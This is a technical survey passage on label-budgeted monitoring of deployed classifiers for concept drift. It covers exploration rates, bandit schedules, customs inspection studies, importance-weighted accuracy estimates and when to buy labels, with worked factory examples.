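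The obvious change, which nobody appears to have tested, is to use a smaller numerator. With 2 in place of K, the rate would fall to 0.5 after 64 steps and 0.37 after 160, and exploration would still grow as n^(2/3). In the example with ten streams, the delay could then be as short as 48 steps if the changed stream led from the start. In practice, it would first have to overtake streams whose statistics were larger by chance.

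A more basic weakness is that ε depends on how long ago the suspected change began, not on how strong the evidence for it is. A stream with T = 7.9, just below the threshold of 8.0, gets the same exploration rate as one with T = 2 if both suspected changes began 100 steps ago. Lowering ε as T rises would send labels where they could trigger an alarm soonest, and ε would rise again automatically when T dropped.

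### Bandits whose rewards change

Bandit research has studied exploration schedules for longer. In a piecewise-stationary bandit, each slot machine's average payout stays constant for a while, then jumps at an unknown time. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far will not notice when another becomes better, so he has to keep trying the others. Researchers measure his success by regret, the total reward he loses compared with always playing the best machine.

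*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) lowers the exploration rate as the time since the last alarm grows. In each exploration round, the algorithm plays each of the K machines once, and the gaps between rounds widen. If one round starts u steps after the last alarm, the next starts (√u + K/(2α))² steps after that alarm, where α is a constant. The exploration rate t steps after an alarm is therefore about α/√t. With α = 5, it is about 50% after 100 steps and 10% after 2,500.

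The square root balances the loss from exploring against the loss from detecting a change late. By step t, exploration has used about 2α√t plays. If a machine changes at that point, the wait for each new reading from an exploration round is about (K/α)√t steps, so the loss from late detection also grows as √t. The two losses stay in proportion whenever the change comes, and the rate can be set without knowing how many changes to expect. Choosing a constant rate requires an estimate of that number, because frequent changes justify more exploration.

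Li and colleagues added this schedule to two existing algorithms in simulations with 20,000 steps and four changes, and both had lower regret than with a constant rate. On data from Yahoo with six machines and eight changes, regret was similar or lower for three algorithms.

*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) instead raises the rate in steps, one after each detected change. Its algorithm also forces regular rounds of exploration. After the (j − 1)th detected change, the rate is η₀√(jK ln(T)/T), where K is the number of machines, T the planned number of steps and η₀ a constant. With ten machines, 100,000 steps and η₀ = 1, the rate starts at 3.4% and reaches 10.7% after nine detections. The rate thus adapts to how often changes are detected, but T must be set in advance, and a deployed monitor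 usually has no end date.

Both schedules exist because exploration reduces reward even when nothing has changed. A monitor has a fixed label budget and its only loss is the delay in detecting a change, so exploring during a quiet period does no harm. Reducing exploration in that period can greatly increase the delay when a change comes. Suppose a monitor with ten streams relied on the exploration rounds of Li and colleagues, with α = 5, to collect 16 readings from a changed stream. This would take about 3,500 steps after 10,000 quiet steps, and about 32,000 after a million. Uniform sampling would take 160 steps in either case.

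The simple model of detection delay does not include the number of changes, which determines the best exploration rate in the bandit problem. The bandit schedules suit a team that pays for each label and may leave part of its budget unspent. For that team, a long quiet period is a reason to buy fewer labels, if it accepts slower detection.

A result about memory from the same field applies more directly. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the ε-greedy rule can lose at least T/8 in reward over T steps, whatever the value of ε, even if rewards change only once. In their example, machine 1 gives a reward of 0.5 throughout, and the others give 0, except that machine 2 switches to 1 halfway through.

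The rule exploits the machine with the highest average over its whole history. With ten machines, 10,000 steps and ε = 0.2, exploration tries machine 2 about 100 times before the change and gets 100 zeros. Machine 2's average passes 0.5 only after about 100 payouts of 1, which takes another 5,000 steps. Raising ε to 0.5 does not help, because exploration then gets about 250 zeros from machine 2 before the change and needs as many payouts of 1 after it. The chance that machine 2's average has not passed 0.5 by the end is at least one half.

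A CUSUM avoids this trap by resetting at zero, and the statistic of Kartzman and colleagues also avoids it. PASS has a version of the problem because it keeps accumulating old labels, and no choice of ε removes it. Mendelson and Tadmor also show that keeping only recent observations has a drawback in the bandit problem. For a standard rule with a sliding window of any length, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), while another known algorithm achieves roughly T^(1/2).

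### Customs inspections in four countries

Customs offices face both problems. An inspection that finds fraud brings in extra duty, so a random inspection has a cost even in quiet times, as in a bandit problem. But officers also need to discover new kinds of fraud, and inspecting only the declarations a model flags creates the selection bias that Revelas and colleagues describe for insurers.

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that most customs offices inspect only about 1 to 5% of imports and that many set aside a small random sample to learn about new fraud. Kim and colleagues replaced the random sample with declarations that their model was unsure about, that differed from one another and that could bring in revenue. On data from three African countries, inspecting a fixed mixture of these and the most suspicious declarations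 eventually found more fraud than inspecting only the most suspicious ones.

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes ADAPT, a method that varies the exploration rate, choosing it in two stages. First, ADAPT converts each import declaration into 16 numbers and measures how far the incoming declarations have drifted from those of the past four weeks. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that would turn one set of points into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The exploration rate must be within 0.25 of this drift score. With a score of 0.3, for example, the rate must lie between 5% and 55%.

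Second, a bandit algorithm picks a rate from that range. Its options are 21 rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. Its reward compares the latest inspection precision with a weighted average of past precision, and the algorithm becomes more likely to pick rates that have worked well.

Mai and colleagues tested ADAPT on 0.4 million to 4.2 million declarations from each of four African countries, which they call M, C, N and T. Officers there had inspected nearly all imports, so the true outcome of almost every declaration was known. The simulated office could inspect only 10% of declarations, or 2% in country M, and chose its exploratory inspections at random. The table shows precision over the last six months as a fraction of the highest possible precision. The best fixed rate is the one that gave the highest precision in those months, so no office could have known it beforehand.

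| Country | Best fixed rate | Precision at that rate | ADAPT | Drift score alone | Bandit alone | No exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 0.299 | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.264 |
| T | 10% | 0.447 | 0.391 | 0.393 | 0.328 | 0.096 |
| M | 0% | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.964 |
| N | 0% | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.510 | 0.874 |

Exploration helped most clearly in country T. Without it, the model ended up no better than random inspection, which scored 0.100, and collected only 1.1% of the available revenue from new importers, compared with 13.2% for ADAPT. Exploration brought no benefit in countries M and N.

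The case for adapting the rate is weaker. ADAPT came close to the best fixed rate in countries C and N, but fell 13% short of it in T and 10% short in M. A fixed rate of 10% would have been a strong alternative. It was the best rate in T and the second best in C from 2018. Only four of the 11 fixed rates performed about as well as ADAPT or better in M, and only three in N, so 10% was probably among them in both countries.

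The bandit did badly by itself, probably because it had too little data to learn from. If the office chooses a rate once a week, it gets about 260 trials in five years, or about 12 for each of the 21 rates. Most of the improvement came from the drift score, but the score's scale is arbitrary. It settled around 0.2 in both C and N, although the best rate was 20% in C and zero in N. In T, it was about 0.3, and the best rate was 10%. A high score may well be a reason to explore more, but there is no evidence in these data that the score itself is the right rate.

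Later customs work has used fixed designs. *GraphFC* (2023), a method for offices with few inspection results, picks declarations from the top of a ranking by predicted fraud and revenue, and its description of the problem includes no exploration. It also notes that inspection rates above 90% are rare, so few offices could repeat the test of Mai and colleagues on their own records. A randomized trial, *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, explores at a rate set in advance. It compares two risk-scoring systems by sending a stratified random sample of declarations to inspection regardless of their scores.

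A more serious limitation for monitoring concept drift is that ADAPT's score compares only the declarations, not their outcomes, so it measures covariate shift. If importers kept declaring the same goods at the same prices but more of the declarations became false, the score would not change.

An exploration rate that responds to concept drift has to depend on labels, for instance through the largest alarm statistic among the regions. Noise would then change the rate as well as the statistic, so the team would have to include the same rule for adjusting the rate in the simulations that set its alarm threshold.

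## Estimating current accuracy from adaptively chosen labels

Whatever exploration rate a team chooses, it needs its labels for two purposes. The first is to detect, with an alarm chart, whether the model has gone wrong in some region. The second is to estimate the model's current average error over all arriving cases, which the people who depend on the model want so they can judge whether it is still worth using. Concentrating labels in suspect regions helps with detection but distorts the estimate of average error.

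Suppose the factory's classifier, which sorts welds into sound and weak, misclassifies 30% of the welds from one worn machine and 2% of all the others. The worn machine makes 5% of the welds, so the true error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%. The policy takes half its labels at random from all traffic and half from the worn machine, so that machine supplies 52.5% of them. The unweighted error rate on the labeled welds is then 0.525 × 30% + 0.475 × 2% = 16.7%, almost five times the true rate. Collecting more labels in the same way narrows the confidence interval around this estimate but does not remove the bias.

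### Weighting the labels

The remedy is the same weighting that restores the guarantee of the running-risk test. Let p(x) be the probability that a random case from the traffic is x, q(x) the probability that the policy draws x, and e(x) the chance that the model is wrong about it. Each label gets the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The expected value of a weighted error is then

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × e(x) = Σ p(x)e(x),

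which is the true error rate. In the example, a label from the worn machine has weight 0.05/0.525, or 0.095, and any other label has weight 0.95/0.475, or 2. The weighted average is 0.525 × 0.095 × 30% + 0.475 × 2 × 2% = 3.4%.

An adaptive policy changes q at every step, so the team has to record each draw's probability at the time of the draw. The formula also requires q to be positive wherever the model can be wrong. If the factory took every label from the worn machine, each label would have weight 0.05 and the estimate would settle at 1.5%. That estimate would leave out errors on all the other machines, and the team couldn't detect the omission from the labels.

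Exploration prevents this and also limits the weights to 1/ε. If a share ε of the labels comes at random from the traffic and the rest from a targeted distribution g, then q(x) = εp(x) + (1 − ε)g(x), which is at least εp(x) however poorly g is chosen. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) describes this mixture under its usual name, defensive importance sampling.

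For errors that count as 0 or 1 and have mean μ, the variance of one weighted label is Σ p(x)w(x)e(x) − μ². The limit on the weights keeps it below μ/ε − μ², which for rare errors is about 1/ε times the variance under random sampling. In the factory it is

- at ε = 0.5: 0.05² × 0.3/0.525 + 0.95² × 0.02/0.475 − 0.034² = 0.038
- at ε = 0.2: 0.05² × 0.3/0.81 + 0.95² × 0.02/0.19 − 0.034² = 0.095

Random sampling gives 0.033. The table shows what this means for 400 labels, or 20 days of testing.

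| Exploration rate (ε) | Largest possible weight | Plain average | Standard error, all labels weighted | Standard error, exploration labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16.7% | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 24.7% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | 28.7% | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |

Nearly all the variance comes from the ordinary machines. At ε = 0.2, they supply only 76 of the 400 labels, and those 76 contain about 1.5 errors on average. Each error has weight 5 and moves the estimate by 1.25 percentage points, so one error more or less changes the reported rate by over a third. Exploration therefore matters for the estimate even when the team knows exactly where the drift is.

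The variance of the accuracy estimate is smallest when each region's share of the labels is proportional to its share of the traffic times the square root of its error rate. This allocation gives the worn machine 17% of the labels (ε = 0.87) and cuts the variance by 24% compared with random sampling. Setting ε = 0.2, which usually gave the fastest alarms in Pyeon and colleagues' simulations, nearly triples the variance compared with random sampling.

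The best allocation depends on the error rates the team is trying to estimate. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives a similar rule for a family of performance measures and faces the same problem. Related work had used the model's own class probabilities in place of the unknown quantities, which led to overconfidence, so the paper uses a separate estimate. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses the case where the aimed distribution is itself an estimate. Its variance analysis has one term that grows with the estimation error and shrinks as 1/δ, where δ is the defensive share, the fraction of samples drawn from the fixed distribution. Another term equals δ/(1 − δ). The defensive share should therefore be larger when the aimed distribution is less certain.

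According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), drawing a fixed number of cases from each part of the mixture is at least as good as splitting them at random. PASS already does this by setting aside ten labels for exploration. But it explores by sampling uniformly from the input space instead of from the traffic, so the limit of 1/ε on the weights does not hold. For example, the standard recipe accounts for half of all welds but only 0.1% of the input space, so a weld made to it can have a weight of 1,000 at ε = 0.5. A team that wants to estimate accuracy with PASS should choose some of the cases to label at random from the traffic. If these make up a quarter of all labeled cases, no weight exceeds 4.

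### Stratified importance sampling

A team can also control the mix of labels directly, by dividing the cases into groups called strata and fixing how many labels each group gets. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine this with importance weights for teams that buy their labels in one batch. The method has four steps:

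1. It divides the batch into strata, for example by predicted class or by the value of some input.
2. It gives stratum j a number of labels nⱼ in proportion to its share sⱼ of the batch.
3. Within each stratum, it draws cases with probability proportional to a score raised to a power between 0.25 and 1. The score is usually the model's uncertainty.
4. It computes a weighted error rate in each stratum and adds these up, multiplying each by sⱼ.

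The estimate is unbiased if every case has a positive chance of selection and the weighted errors have finite variance. Label counts are rounded down, so when 20 labels are available, a stratum with less than 5% of the batch gets none. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merge very small strata with their neighbours. This is sensible for estimating an average, but it hides a fault confined to one small stratum.

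The method beats plain stratified sampling when weighting lowers the variance within strata on average, even if it raises it in some of them. The paper also gives an exact condition for beating plain importance sampling, but the proof contains a slip. It treats Σ rⱼeⱼ and Σ sⱼeⱼ as equal, where eⱼ is the error rate in stratum j and rⱼ is the stratum's share of the labels under importance sampling. In the factory at ε = 0.5, the first sum is 16.7% and the second 3.4%. Redoing the calculation for n labels gives

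variance without strata − variance with strata = (1/n) × [Σ sⱼ(sⱼ/rⱼ − 1)Tⱼ + B],

where Tⱼ is the variance of the weighted errors within stratum j, and B is the variance of sⱼeⱼ/rⱼ between strata. B is never negative, so strata always help, or at least do no harm, when importance sampling would have given each one its normal share of the labels anyway. They can hurt when it would have sent extra labels to the strata with the most variable errors, because proportional allocation gives up that advantage.

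Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the designs on six datasets by drawing many samples from cases whose labels they already had. The table gives random sampling's mean squared error divided by that of each design, so a value of 2 means the design had half the mean squared error of random sampling. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and the experiment used its 10,000 test images. The company data come from an unnamed firm's deployed model.

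| Data (error rate) | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Stratified importance | Adaptive stratified | Adaptive importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1.0%) | 100 | 0.95 | 12.56 | 14.36 | 1.02 | 10.31 |
| MNIST (1.0%) | 400 | 0.91 | 11.43 | 13.62 | 0.93 | 11.03 |
| Breast cancer (2.5%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Company data (0.4%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 | – | – |
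| Company data (0.4%) | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 | – | – |
| Credit default (18.9%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 | – | – |

On MNIST with 100 labels, the adaptive importance sampler had about a tenth of random sampling's squared error, while adaptive stratification improved on random sampling by only 2%. With 400 labels, adaptive stratification was 7% less efficient than random sampling. The standard errors for the two stratification results were 0.08 and 0.06, so both are consistent with no difference from random sampling.

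The two designs use different information. On MNIST, the strata were the predicted digits, and a good classifier is wrong about roughly 1% of images whichever digit it predicts. Even if the error rate were 0.5% for half the digits and 1.5% for the other half, the ideal allocation would reduce the estimate's variance by only about 7%. An adaptive design would have to learn those rates from ten labels per digit, which would include an average of only 0.1 errors for each digit.

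The importance sampler scores each image separately, and most of the classifier's few errors are among the images it is unsure about. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of images, and 3% of the images contain 97% of those errors. The best design then takes half its labels from that 3%, which cuts the variance about ninefold compared with random sampling. A sample of 100 labels would include about 16 errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would include one on average and none 37% of the time.

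The gain on MNIST therefore comes mainly from the confidence scores rather than from adaptation. In the paper's main comparison, adaptive importance sampling beat the fixed designs, but only with the score raised to the power 0.25. With the power 0.5, fixed stratified importance sampling beat the adaptive version at every sample size from 100 to 600. A team would not know the best power beforehand, so an adaptive method may still be the safer choice.

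The gains were smaller on the other datasets. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling was slightly worse than random sampling, probably because the score was a poor guide to the errors. Adding strata eliminated the loss. The credit figure overstates the method's advantage. Over eight sample sizes from 200 to 2,000, the method's relative efficiency on the credit data ranged from 0.87 to 1.42 with no clear trend and averaged about 1.09. Searching for errors helps less when nearly a fifth of all predictions are wrong.

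None of these tests included drift, which matters because concept drift does not change the model's scores. Suppose half the labels go to the 10% of cases the model is least sure about, and the model is wrong on 9% of those cases and 0.1% of the rest. The variance of the estimate is then about a third of random sampling's. If drift raises the error rate among the confident cases to 3%, the same design has a variance 41% higher than random sampling's. The estimate is still unbiased, but it becomes less precise just when the team needs it. Concentrating the labels more heavily on uncertain cases could make the loss of precision far greater, so it is worth drawing a fixed share of the labels at random within each stratum.

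### Deciding when to buy labels

An estimate of current accuracy also goes out of date. The factory could average over 20 days to get a standard error of one point, but the result would partly describe a model and a process from three weeks ago. If the team can save its labeling budget for later, it has to decide when to use it.

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) gives an early theory of this choice. At every step, the policy must report either the model's accuracy (the estimation problem) or only whether accuracy is above or below a threshold (the decision problem). The total loss is cQ + R, where Q is the average number of labels per step, c is the price of a label, and R is the monitoring error. In the estimation problem, R is the average absolute error. In the decision problem, R is the distance between the true accuracy and the threshold, counted only at steps where the policy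 puts accuracy on the wrong side.

MLDemon collects labels in batches of consecutive cases, so it needs no importance weights. Between batches, it measures how much the inputs have shifted. It fits a line relating this shift to the change in accuracy between batches. If the line predicts well and the inputs have barely shifted, MLDemon postpones the next batch. If the line predicts poorly, it collects batches at regular intervals. In the decision problem, it also waits longer when accuracy is far from the threshold.

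If accuracy changes by at most a small amount v per step, no policy can guarantee that its total loss, meaning labeling cost plus estimation error, shrinks faster than v^(1/4) as v becomes small. MLDemon achieves this rate apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from balancing labeling cost against error. An estimate with error s takes about 1/s² labels and stays roughly that accurate for s/v steps, so the policy needs about v/s³ labels per step. If each label costs c, the total loss is about cv/s³ + s, which is smallest when s is proportional to v^(1/4). The minimum loss is then also proportional to v^(1/4), so it only doubles when drift is 16 times as fast.

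The number of labels needed per day grows with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number by about eight. At the factory's error rate of 3.4%, a standard error of two percentage points takes about 82 random labels. If the rate moves by at most 0.1 points a day, the team can draw a new batch every 20 days and keep drift between batches within two points, which takes about four labels a day. Reducing both the standard error and the drift allowance to one point takes 328 labels every ten days, or about 33 a day, which is more than the laboratory can test.

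Buying labels on a fixed timetable has the same guarantee as MLDemon. Using the inputs helps only in favourable cases, where MLDemon can need a quarter to a half as many labels for estimation. An older rule, Request-and-Reverify, buys labels only after the inputs have shifted, and its worst-case cost does not shrink as drift slows.

The experiments used spam filtering, rain forecasts and the recognition of faces as more people wore masks. MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than the timetable for the same average error. On the weather data, input shifts did not predict accuracy well, and MLDemon saved no labels. On the face data, Request-and-Reverify missed the slow early decline and requested labels only near the end, when the large change came. The estimates were coarse, with target errors averaging about 6 to 10 percentage points, so the savings may not carry over to a team that needs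 to distinguish 3% from 5%.

### Silent drift

Pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, so a rule based only on the inputs will not request labels in response to it. MLDemon's labelling schedule guards against this as long as its policy never relies entirely on the inputs. Ginart and colleagues show that a policy that does can permanently stop requesting labels. The method in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* lacks this safeguard because it sets each window's labelling rate in proportion to the number of changes its detector finds in unlabelled traffic. This saved about a sixth of the labels, but a window with no detected changes gets none.

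Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies monitors that label a fraction b of cases and decide when to request labels using only earlier labels. Cao proves that, in the worst case, any such monitor must wait about 1/b cases after a change for its next label, or 100 cases at a rate of 1%. This wait adds to the time needed to gather evidence. A monitor that uses the inputs to trigger labeling can avoid the wait if the harmful change also shifts the inputs.

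The proof needs a limit on false alarms during an initial period, because a minimum average time to false alarm (ARL0) is not enough. A monitor could raise an alarm immediately in most runs, chosen at random, and label everything in the rest. It could still meet the required ARL0, and every run that continued past the first step would detect changes quickly.

Cao tested the rules on US census data, using models trained on Californians to predict income and commuting time. The input trigger starts labeling every case when the average input moves. With a budget of 0.2% on the commuting task, it detected harmful input shifts after 858 to 1,051 cases, and the best of three rules that used only past labels took 18 to 19 times as long. Cao then changed the outcomes but not the inputs, and ran each rule 500 times for up to 200,000 cases. The input trigger missed the change in all 500 runs, while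 a rule based on past labels missed it in two.

A combined rule, which split the budget equally, missed 49. In the income task with a 1% budget, it took an average of 9,614 cases to detect silent drift, about twice the 4,906 for past labels alone, because only half of its budget went to detecting such drift. For harmful input shifts, it was practically as fast as the input trigger. The half of the budget that ignores the inputs works much like an exploration rate, since it is the only protection against changes that the trigger cannot detect.

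The input trigger's speed requires more labels than most laboratories could supply, because its label budget applies only while the inputs look normal. When Cao moved the income model from California to Washington, DC, the model's error fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, yet the trigger requested more than 99.7% of the labels. In South Dakota, the inputs had shifted by a comparable amount, but the error rose to 27.8%. A factory limited to twenty tests a day could not respond to either shift at the measured speed.

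### One check at a time across many sites

Some owners run copies of one model at many sites and want to know how widespread a problem is. *Offloading and Managing Change in Cloud-Assisted Machine Learning Systems* (Beytur, 2026) studies a company that can check one device, or client, per step. The company sends one of the client's cases to a larger model on a server and treats the server's answer as the true label. Updating every device is not worthwhile when only a few have degraded, so the company wants an alarm when more than a given fraction f* of clients have lost at least a given amount of accuracy.

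Beytur's greedy policy keeps a CUSUM for each client. If the alarm requires six bad clients, the policy checks the client with the sixth-highest CUSUM, because the top five already count as bad and more evidence about them would not bring the alarm closer. The other policy checks clients uniformly at random and combines the results in one statistic, which includes an estimate of the affected fraction f. This estimate is unbiased before the policy limits it to the range above f*, because every client is equally likely to be checked.

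Suppose N clients all have accuracy a, a fraction f of them then lose d in accuracy, and the target fraction is f*. Let C = 2a(1 − a) ln(ARL0)/d². The greedy policy's delay is about NCf*, and the random policy's delay would be about C/(f − f*)² if f were known. With 50 clients, an accuracy of 90%, a loss of ten percentage points, a target fraction of 10% and an ARL0 of 100,000, the greedy policy's delay is about 1,040 steps. The random policy's delay is about 20,700 steps if 20% of clients are affected and 1,300 if half are. With 500 clients, the greedy policy's delay rises to 10,400 steps, while the random policy's delays stay the same.

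The simulations broadly match the formula. With 50 clients, the greedy policy was faster when 20% were affected, and random checks were faster when half were. The formula predicts a slight advantage for the greedy policy when half are affected, probably because it leaves out the checks on healthy clients. Both policies depend on the server's large model being right. If drift causes the same errors in the large model as in the small one, their answers agree and neither policy detects anything.

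### Labels that also pay for repairs

After an alarm, the same laboratory also has to supply labels for retraining. The team can use the same label for both testing and retraining if it tests the model first, because a model tested on its own training data would look more accurate than it is.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a method that follows this order. For each batch, PORTAL chooses one of several prediction rules for an image classifier. All the rules make their predictions before any label arrives, so each label tests every rule. PORTAL later uses the same labels to train a better rule for future batches. It stops requesting labels for choosing a rule when the remaining budget could not change the choice, or when the likely gain would not justify another label.

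On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, every learning policy had 393 labels. PORTAL used an average of 70.8 labels both to choose between rules and for training, and used the rest only for training. It reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for one of the fixed rules used throughout. Another policy used all 393 labels to compare rules on examples where they disagreed, then trained on the same labels, and reached 70.3%. Both policies had learned almost equally good new rules, so most of the difference between them came from choosing when to use those rules.

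Old labels can also make a policy's estimated uncertainty so low that it requests no new ones. In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues reversed the relation between predictions and true classes without changing the predictions. A version that kept all its old evidence treated the choice as settled and requested no labels, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Multiplying the old counts by 0.9 at each step brought accuracy back to 67.7%. Periodic checks also helped, and 92% of runs recovered within ten batches of an abrupt change.

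Unweighted labels from a biased sample are especially harmful when a team compares two models. Suppose the new model is better by two percentage points on the traffic, but the old one is better by one point on the labelled cases, and the per-label difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the formula of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the team picks the wrong model 58% of the time with 100 labels, 84% with 2,500 and 98% with 10,000. With a random sample, the chance of a wrong choice would fall from 34% with 100 labels to 2% with 2,500.

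The same risk arises wherever a policy selects labels for training. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) spreads a limited number of labels over a long stream by choosing batches in which an update is likely to be reliable, then labelling the one case in each that should correct the model most. This selection suits training, but the labelled cases are not a representative sample for estimating current accuracy. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the unweighted average loss of its labelled cases to choose an intervention within a limited budget, so those cases need to be representative. It also cannot compute the losses until the labels arrive, so if the laboratory takes a week, the factory chooses its repair using last week's error rate.

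A repaired model needs a fresh audit before it returns to service. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) allowed 300 labels per attempt and up to four attempts to repair classifiers that screen for unsafe content. The repairs passed in 79 of 100 episodes of drift, and in 87 when the audit was limited only by the supply of data. The other 13 did not pass with any number of labels, which suggests that a cap on labels stops few repairs from passing. However, repeated attempts weaken the test. If a bad repair has a 5% chance of passing one audit by luck, four independent attempts give it a 19% chance, so a team that allows retries should set a stricter pass mark from the start.
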